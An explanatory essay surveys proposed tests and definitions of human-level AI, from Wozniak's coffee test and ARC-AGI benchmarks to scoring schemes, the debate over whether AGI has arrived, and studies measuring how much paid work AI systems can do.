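Steve Wozniak's coffee test began as his 2007 prediction that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee (Gunz, 2026, *The robot coffee test*). A participant in a meeting on AGI later turned the remark into "The Wozniak Test", in which a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. According to Foresight Institute's *AGI roadmap meeting*, the participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded program could not. They thought the Turing test set too high a bar and, because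 it involved fooling a judge, measured the wrong thing. Assembly Magazine reports that Wozniak has since challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his own house and brew a perfect cup.

The task is difficult because the house is unfamiliar. The robot would have to find the coffee, a mug and the machine, and then work out which buttons to press, whereas a factory robot can repeat the same movements all day.

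A robot arm in Edinburgh has done part of the coffee test. According to The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges*, it takes spoken instructions, searches a kitchen for a mug, works out how to open drawers whose mechanisms it has never encountered, and measures and mixes ground coffee in a set ratio. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025) describes the kitchen as busy, so the arm also had to cope with changing surroundings. But an arm can't walk into a house and find the kitchen, and mixing coffee by hand is easier than operating a stranger's coffee machine.

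TechSpot describes Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, filling and tamping the coffee holder of an espresso maker in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. Nothing suggests that the kitchen or the espresso maker was new to it. Separate demonstrations have therefore included unfamiliar drawers and a real coffee machine, but neither robot entered a stranger's home and completed the whole task.

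One experiment suggests that the robot's mechanics were not the only obstacle. In the LessWrong post *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a person did the physical work while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave directions. By the author's count, the model made three mistakes that it could not recover from without human help, in a task that would take an experienced person about seven minutes. If such mistakes occur at a constant rate of three every seven minutes, the chance of finishing without one is about 5%. That figure is very rough because it comes from a single attempt, with a model that others have since overtaken.

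### The robot college student test

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, proposed that a machine should enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree. A human-sounding persona would not help it much, because it would have to learn new material in many subjects, such as organic chemistry, and pass exams on it. The test would take years rather than minutes.

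Even getting into university once looked hard for an AI. In 2011, researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics set out to build one that could get into the University of Tokyo by March 2022. They gave up in 2016, after a prototype scored too low on a standard admissions test and they found limits on the kinds of question it could process (UCLA Faculty Association, 2016).

A year later a robot called Bina48 completed a course in the philosophy of love at a Californian university. According to a news report reposted by Waldo Lydecker's Journal (2017), it joined class discussions, gave a presentation with a student partner and took part in a debate. The instructor called this remarkable, but one course is a small part of a degree, and this one had no laboratory sessions.

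Written exams are probably the easiest part of the test for current LLMs. Remembering first-year material in the third year, doing practical work and contributing to group projects are harder. Universities also don't examine everything they expect of a graduate. People who pass can generally find the lecture hall and learn a new job afterwards, so universities assume this of everyone who passes.

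### Why single tasks mislead

Most of these proposals rely on the inference that a machine that can do one task can also do related ones. This works for people, since anyone who can work out which object is too large for a suitcase can also pack one, and anyone who can make coffee in a strange kitchen can probably wash the cup. But a machine can have one of these abilities without the others. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of a chess champion that can't play checkers. Similarly, a robot trained on thousands of kitchens could pass the coffee test and be unable to do anything else.

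The Total Turing Test avoids this problem by requiring a machine to do everything a person can, but that makes it impractical to run. A common alternative is a varied set of tasks. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) proposed seven scenarios as milestones. More recently, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a group of academics who argue that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates".

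Suppose a system without general intelligence has a one-in-five chance of finding a shortcut through any given test. Its chance of passing seven tests this way is about 1 in 78,000 if the shortcuts are independent, but still one in five if the same shortcut works for all seven. Real sets of tests fall in between. Training on most of the web helps an LLM with tests of pronouns, stories and exam questions at once, and the answers to all of them may be in its training data. Text helps less with a physical task such as opening a stiff drawer, so including one makes a common shortcut less likely.

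A test made up of varied tasks must also either forbid combining specialised programs or use tasks that the developers haven't seen. ARC-AGI uses unseen puzzles, while Nilsson's employment test gets its variety from the range of jobs that people do.

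## Scores and levels of general ability

Judging whether a machine has human-level intelligence from a varied set of tests requires a way to combine the results. Researchers have proposed averaging a machine's success over every possible task, measuring how efficiently it learns new tasks, scoring it on the abilities that psychologists test in people, and placing it on a scale of levels. A machine can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, which partly explains why experts disagree about whether AGI already exists.

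### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for common features in definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed this definition as a formula.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Nobody tells the player whether the coins are fair, so an intelligent player has to learn from experience which guess pays best.

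The agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
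- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that the weighted rewards from all the environments are added together.

The formula needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Intelligence tests for people also reward choosing the simplest explanation. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both the rule "add two" and a more complicated formula whose next value is 58, but examiners accept only 10.

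Suppose there were only three environments, with the following invented complexities and rewards:

| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing coin tosses | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alternating between "up" and "down" | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The simple learner scores 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8, or 0.225, about 230 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score low, because it plays chess extremely well but would get very little reward anywhere else.

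One objection is that nobody can compute the score. To establish an environment's complexity, someone would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. In practice they run a finite number of checks, but defining randomness by those checks would be a mistake, because someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all.

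Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, showed how to estimate the score. They generated programs from random bits and used each one as an environment. A given program comes up half as often as one that is one bit shorter, so simple environments appear more often without calculated weights. They discarded programs that ran for too long and averaged the agent's rewards over the rest.

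The other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the three complexities might be 10 bits for the coin game, 11 for alternating and 2 for chess. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the simple learner about 0.0009, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

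Legg and Hutter note that program lengths in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But in this example a difference of 8 bits changes a weight by a factor of 256. They suggest allowing only simple reference machines and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but admit that they have no elegant solution. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective". Legg and Veness, however, thought it could support a useful test, and used a very simple language with eight basic commands. They also considered a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that common challenges would get the most weight. Someone would then have to decide which challenges are common, a judgment the formula was meant to avoid.

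The greater weight given to simple environments is also open to dispute. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

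A more basic problem with using the measure to judge when machines reach human-level intelligence is that nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. The desk-work system's knowledge of tax law would hardly count either, because the measure gives little weight to environments that take a long program to describe, such as a tax office.

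### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's measure gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from experience, but it doesn't account for how much computing they use. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider its smaller brain a reason to call it more intelligent than the person.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. This efficiency depends on the range of tasks, how far each differs from what the system has met before, what the system knew at the start (its priors) and how much experience it needed. Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill at a particular task, because developers can raise that skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data.

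Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 100 games and the other after 10 million. They have equal skill, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about the proposal, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That seems right. An elderly mathematician who learns new subjects slowly may still solve problems that no one else can, and most people would call her intelligent.

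Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to fit his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The design controls the quantities in the definition. Everyone sees the same few examples and so gets the same small amount of experience. The puzzles require only knowledge that people develop very early, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, so having read more doesn't help. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers shouldn't help either.

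### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on the puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The foundation recounts the puzzles' history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2020 the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the private test puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Training LLMs on more text barely helped. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5% with a model that kept training on the examples during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, then brought rapid progress. *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated.

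ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with about 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure all were solvable. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, though competition entries have strict limits on computing, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Leading commercial models improved quickly on the same puzzles.

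It is unclear how much of this progress would count as intelligence under Chollet's definition, which discounts skill gained through practice. A developer can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes something like this happened with both sets, perhaps unintentionally. It found that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' number code for colors in its reasoning, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI.

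*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

### ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games, the first major change of format since 2019. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation wanted to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, has a handful of possible moves, and isn't told the controls, the rules or how to win.

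The score for a level is the number of moves a typical successful person needs divided by the number the machine needs, then squared. If a person takes 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and each level's score has a cap so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total.

A machine can therefore solve every game and still get a low score. In a game with five levels, a machine that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. One that completes all five but always takes twice as many moves as a person scores 25%.

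The human baseline represents a typical successful player, who is more able than the typical person. The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and only two had to complete it for it to qualify, so any one person may be unable to solve them all. The baseline for moves leaves out anyone who didn't finish the level.

At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one version of the test and 99.9% in another. The versions differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning:

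| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A game takes many moves, so the model needs to remember what it learned from earlier ones. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and OpenAI's software condenses the conversation when it gets long. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so much of its difficulty with the Standard harness probably came from losing what it had already worked out.

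OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same two kinds of memory (retained reasoning and condensed conversations). According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news outlets later compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score.

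Either harness is defensible. The Standard one treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter retains a model's reasoning between moves, which is closer to a person's situation, because people don't lose their train of thought. Retaining reasoning is also useful for almost any long task, whereas the harnesses that the foundation originally wanted to keep off its official leaderboard contained strategies for these particular games. One of those raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

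With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On this measure it learned these games more efficiently than people, but it cost more. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it.

### Ten abilities from psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, bases its list of tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

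The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and a machine that matches a well-educated adult on all of them scores 100%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the list omits six physical or sensory domains from one standard version of the theory, which includes abilities such as smell and touch. A machine could therefore reach 100% without a body. The published scores cover two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

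| Ability (out of 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

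Both models are well behind the current ones, so the totals are a poor guide to AI in late 2026, but they do show the problem with averages. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories. If it had full marks on the other nine abilities, it would score 90%, and someone who saw only the total would think it was nearly at human level, even though it could not remember what a colleague had taught it a few days earlier.

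*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its scores include a zero. (The paper gives GPT-5's total as 58%, but the ten scores add up to 57%.)

The geometric mean has the opposite fault of being too sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 could store long-term memories just 1% as well as an educated adult, its geometric mean would jump from zero to about 39%, although the model would be hardly any more useful. A third rule would use the lowest score as the overall score, which matches the idea that a human-level machine must be at least as good as a person at everything. Which rule to use depends on whether one ability can make up for another, and this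 varies by job. A translator can manage with poor arithmetic, for example, but few jobs can be done without forming new memories.

Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in borrowing the list of abilities from psychology. Psychologists fixed it before anyone knew how AI systems would perform, so a developer can't pass by choosing the abilities its system is good at. Aguilera Briones distinguishes the list's independent origin from later choices, such as the weights and how to adapt the tests for machines.

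Legg and Hutter had already objected that a machine could earn a respectable score on psychological tests by being just a collection of programs for answering common test questions, and be next to useless at anything else. Testing ten abilities instead of one makes this less likely, but the correlations that justify the tests were measured in people, and nobody knows whether they hold for machines.

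### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, whose comparison group is adults who already have the skill in question, replace the single score with two ratings. One is how well a system performs, and the other is whether it is narrow or general. Their scale has six levels:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | People doing tasks through an online marketplace |
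| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

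Rating performance and generality separately avoids having to call Deep Blue either brilliant or stupid, since it performs at the 99th percentile or above, but only at chess. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI, the second level with general ability, is closest to what many people have meant by AGI.

The desk-work system is at least Competent at 95% of the tasks in desk jobs. Whether it is Competent AGI depends on how well it does cognitive tasks outside the office and learns new skills. It also depends on what share of tasks counts as "most", which the scale doesn't specify. Two people could therefore apply the scale carefully to the same system and assign different levels.

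Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability. Their scale runs from an AI that people use as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that works by itself. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. A company could have the desk-work system suggest answers to its tax staff or let it file the returns alone, and the system's ability would be the same either way.

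Others treat some autonomy as part of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions because the foundation considers finding a goal part of what the test measures. *A Definition of AGI* excludes autonomous action, but Aguilera Briones notes that it doesn't state whether a system that performs well only when prompted should qualify.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In early 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that current LLMs already have human-level general intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the AI researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Johnson, who wrote about the article for their university, gives the main steps of the argument:

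1. General intelligence means competence in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and more than superficial performance within them.
2. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual person has either. It doesn't require a human-like mind or a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.
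3. People judge each other's intelligence by accumulating evidence, and the same method should apply to machines. The first tier of evidence is ordinary conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve.
4. LLMs have reached the first two tiers. If that is enough for a person to count as generally intelligent, it is enough for an LLM.

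Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about LLMs, replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the *Nature* article redefines AGI. They argue that the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks is weak evidence of such competence because developers can train for the test.

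Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that the same answers can come from different processes. In one experiment, LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment and the models to give confident ratings. The researchers add that LLMs lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

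Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The reply cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few firms report meaningful returns. Both depend on adoption as well as ability, and a machine can be as able as a person before firms have reorganised their work around it. The claim about unfamiliar situations has weakened since early 2026, because Astra has learned games it had never seen, without instructions and usually in fewer moves than people. Memorised answers can't easily explain this, but it doesn't show that Astra would be reliable in a hospital or a courtroom.

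The *Nature* argument also has the gap that weakens single-task tests. Step 4 treats expert work as evidence of general intelligence because it is good evidence in people, but a machine may do expert work without the ordinary abilities that go with it in a person. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing memories. A defender could reply that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. That reply is fair if the question is whether LLMs have a mind worth calling intelligent, but not if the question is whether they can do ordinary jobs, because most people with severe amnesia can't do one unaided.

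Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, also disputes the method itself, objecting that the *Nature* article relies on functionalism, the theory that what a mind does is what makes it a mind. Legg and Hutter openly accept a similar view. If an agent succeeds in a wide enough range of environments, they don't care whether it understands anything or just has a gigantic table of answers. Forecasters can set this disagreement aside, because they can use a definition based on what machines can do without settling whether machines think.

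The two sides also differ on autonomy. According to Johnson, the *Nature* authors hold that it doesn't contribute to a system's intelligence, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues count the lack of self-directed behavior as a failure to meet the original standard. The two sides could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

In a comment on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt calls Astra "the best model we've ever tested", but ARC Prize declines to call it AGI. It had said from the start that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it notes that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and regards each set of tests as a measure of how far machines still fall short of that. This is a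 reasonable way to direct research, but it can't establish when AGI arrives, because ARC Prize plans to replace each test once machines have mastered it.

A final group doubts that any single threshold is worth looking for. Critics of the phrase "human-level" object that neither people nor tasks form a fixed standard, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* suggests that testing for AGI may not be the best way to measure AI's abilities and effects. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* offers an explanation of uneven abilities that supports this doubt. It argues that reasoning models do best where they have plenty of knowledge of a subject and software can check their answers automatically, as in programming. If so, a model's strengths reflect where companies have found it worthwhile to collect data and build such checks, and its average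 score would be a poor guide to its performance in other fields.

The argument is persuasive against using one score to predict what a machine can do, but a threshold can still be meaningful for a particular purpose. A hospital choosing a system to read scans needs to know its visual ability and error rate, and has little use for its mathematics score. An employer can likewise ask whether a machine does the work a job requires, at an acceptable standard and cost.

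## Human level defined by paid work

Several definitions of human-level machine intelligence are based on whether machines can do the work people are paid for. These definitions don't need a theory of intelligence, because people have already divided useful work into jobs and set wages for them.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, meant his employment test to replace the Turing test. AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do. Progress toward passing would be measured by the share of listed jobs that machines could do, so 300 jobs on a list of 1,500 would score 20%.

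Nilsson meant his test to cover every kind of paid job. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of 22, which includes receptionist, roofer's helper, computer programmer, dishwasher, paralegal and marriage counselor. The sample came from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to his lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). Because some of the jobs are physical, a machine needs a body to get full marks. Foresight Institute points out that the job of housekeeping cleaner includes everything in the coffee test.

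Nilsson preferred his test mainly because a human-level machine should be able to do many of the things people do, and jobs are a large, ready-made sample of those things. The score is also a fraction, so it can show progress long before any machine passes. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered by asking what else they thought "human-level" meant, since people do all of those jobs.

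Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two AI researchers who opposed using the Turing test to measure progress, also rejected human-level AI as a goal, arguing that human cognition is not in short supply. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) replied that employers will always want something cheaper than people, however many people there are, and that scientists will keep building models of the brain to understand it.

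Nilsson's test is whether machines could do people's jobs, even if employers have not replaced anyone. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, notes that he first asked for programs that could perform these jobs and later specified that only the capability to automate them mattered. His reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

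MIRI suggests running the test with an agreed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's license. It considers this a little unfair, because probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But it says many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. The test would also be fair if several systems could divide the jobs among themselves, as employees do.

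Sharing the list would also let specialised programs score well. According to MIRI, Google built its driverless car with the help of precise maps of almost every road it might use. A company could automate taxi driving that way without getting closer to automating anything else. Nilsson hoped for what he called "habile" systems, which would learn to use tools as people do, but one such system would get the same score on his test as a thousand separate programs.

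### OpenAI's charter and Suleyman's test

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires machines to outperform people, whereas Nilsson's employment test requires only acceptable work. It also requires high autonomy, which rules out systems that need constant correction. Its threshold is "most" work, weighted in some way by economic value, while Nilsson counted jobs.

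Machines could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. Machines that did every job exactly as well as the people who now do it would pass the employment test but would not meet the charter's definition, because they wouldn't outperform anyone. Machines that far outperformed people at 60% of the work but couldn't do the rest could meet the charter's definition and fail the employment test.

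In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which an AI system is given $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within a few months by trading online. To do this honestly, the system would have to find a product, arrange for someone to make it, and market and sell it, with very little human help. The result is easy to check and depends on many steps going right.

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels of AGI, consider this test narrower than OpenAI's definition. A machine that fails it may also still be as capable as most people, because very few people could multiply their money by ten in a few months. And a machine could pass by luck, since one that staked everything on a fair bet paying ten times the stake would succeed one time in ten. The organisers would have to restrict how the machine could make the money, or repeat the test many times.

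### Tasks, jobs and wages

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's claim that with real human-level AI "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". But the employment test counts jobs, and counting tasks instead can give a very different result.

Suppose an insurance adjuster earns $50,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year, and the job consists of ten tasks. Software can do nine of them, such as checking policies and drafting letters, and those nine take 1,200 hours. The tenth, negotiating with claimants in person, takes the other 800. If the insurer hired people for each task separately, it would pay $15 an hour for the nine routine tasks and $40 an hour for the negotiation.

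| What is counted | Calculation | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Working hours | 1,200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Wages at each task's market rate | $18,000 of $50,000 | 36% |
| Whole jobs | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The software does "most" of the adjuster's work if work means tasks or hours, but not if it means wages. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which measure to use. None of the four figures shows how many people would keep their jobs. The software can't do an adjuster's whole job, but negotiation takes up only 40% of adjusters' time, so an insurer with ten adjusters could handle the same claims with four.

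### Measuring machines at work

Three groups of researchers have tried to measure how much paid work AI can do. One of them, a team at OpenAI, built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The team chose occupations with high total wages in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete a task.

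Other experts from the same occupation then compared the products without being told who or what had made them. In 47.6% of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks, they judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the human expert's. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, since xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two experts gave the same judgment only 71% of the time. More importantly, the requests included all the context a model needed. Performance got worse when the researchers supplied less, and employees often have to find out for themselves what a task involves.

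*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on whole projects. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gathered 240 past projects, mostly by paying freelancers on Upwork for samples of their work. The projects, which include architecture, video production, game development and data analysis, took people 28.9 hours on average, and the most expensive cost over $10,000. An AI system counts as automating a project if at least two of three evaluators decide that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

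The best system, an AI agent called Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. Across all systems, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. In one failure, the client had asked for an eight-minute video and received one that lasted eight seconds. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for charts.

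The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of submissions would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers also checked every submission marked as successful, which is better evidence that the successes were real.

Mazeika and colleagues also added up what freelancers had charged for the projects each system completed. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it did best on cheaper projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each automated 2.1% of the projects, but Claude's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

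The broadest study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), comes from the MIT FutureTech research group. It started with 18,786 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and kept the 11,768 in which GPT-4 judged that an LLM could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words.

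People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 means the answer meets the minimum standard and a manager could use it without edits. A score of 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. The results cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Sixty percent of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

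Those averages include small and old models. The best models available in the second quarter of 2024 met the minimum standard about 60% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure was above 70%. If the trend continued, models would succeed at 88% to 97% of such text-based tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because the growth in computing power behind the trend may slow.

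### Why the success rates differ

All three studies tested models that are now at least a year old, so their scores understate what AI can do in late 2026. But the gap between the scores still needs an explanation.

| Study | What the AI produces | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | A text of up to 700 words | Usable without edits | 60% (all models) |
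| Mertens and colleagues | A text of up to 700 words | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% (all models) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Files such as slides or spreadsheets | As good as an expert's | 47.6% (best model) |
| Mazeika and colleagues | A whole freelance project | Acceptable to a client and as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% (best system) |

Differences in which models were tested can't explain much of the gap between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index results, since GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were tested on both.

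A more plausible explanation is that freelance projects are longer and have more parts that can go wrong, but length alone doesn't account for a success rate of 2.5%. A system that did each part correctly 90% of the time would complete only 2.5% of 35-part projects without a mistake. However, Mertens and colleagues found that the success rate is only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long. Their fitted curve gives a success rate of about 54% for a 29-hour task, which is roughly the average length of a project in the Remote Labor Index.

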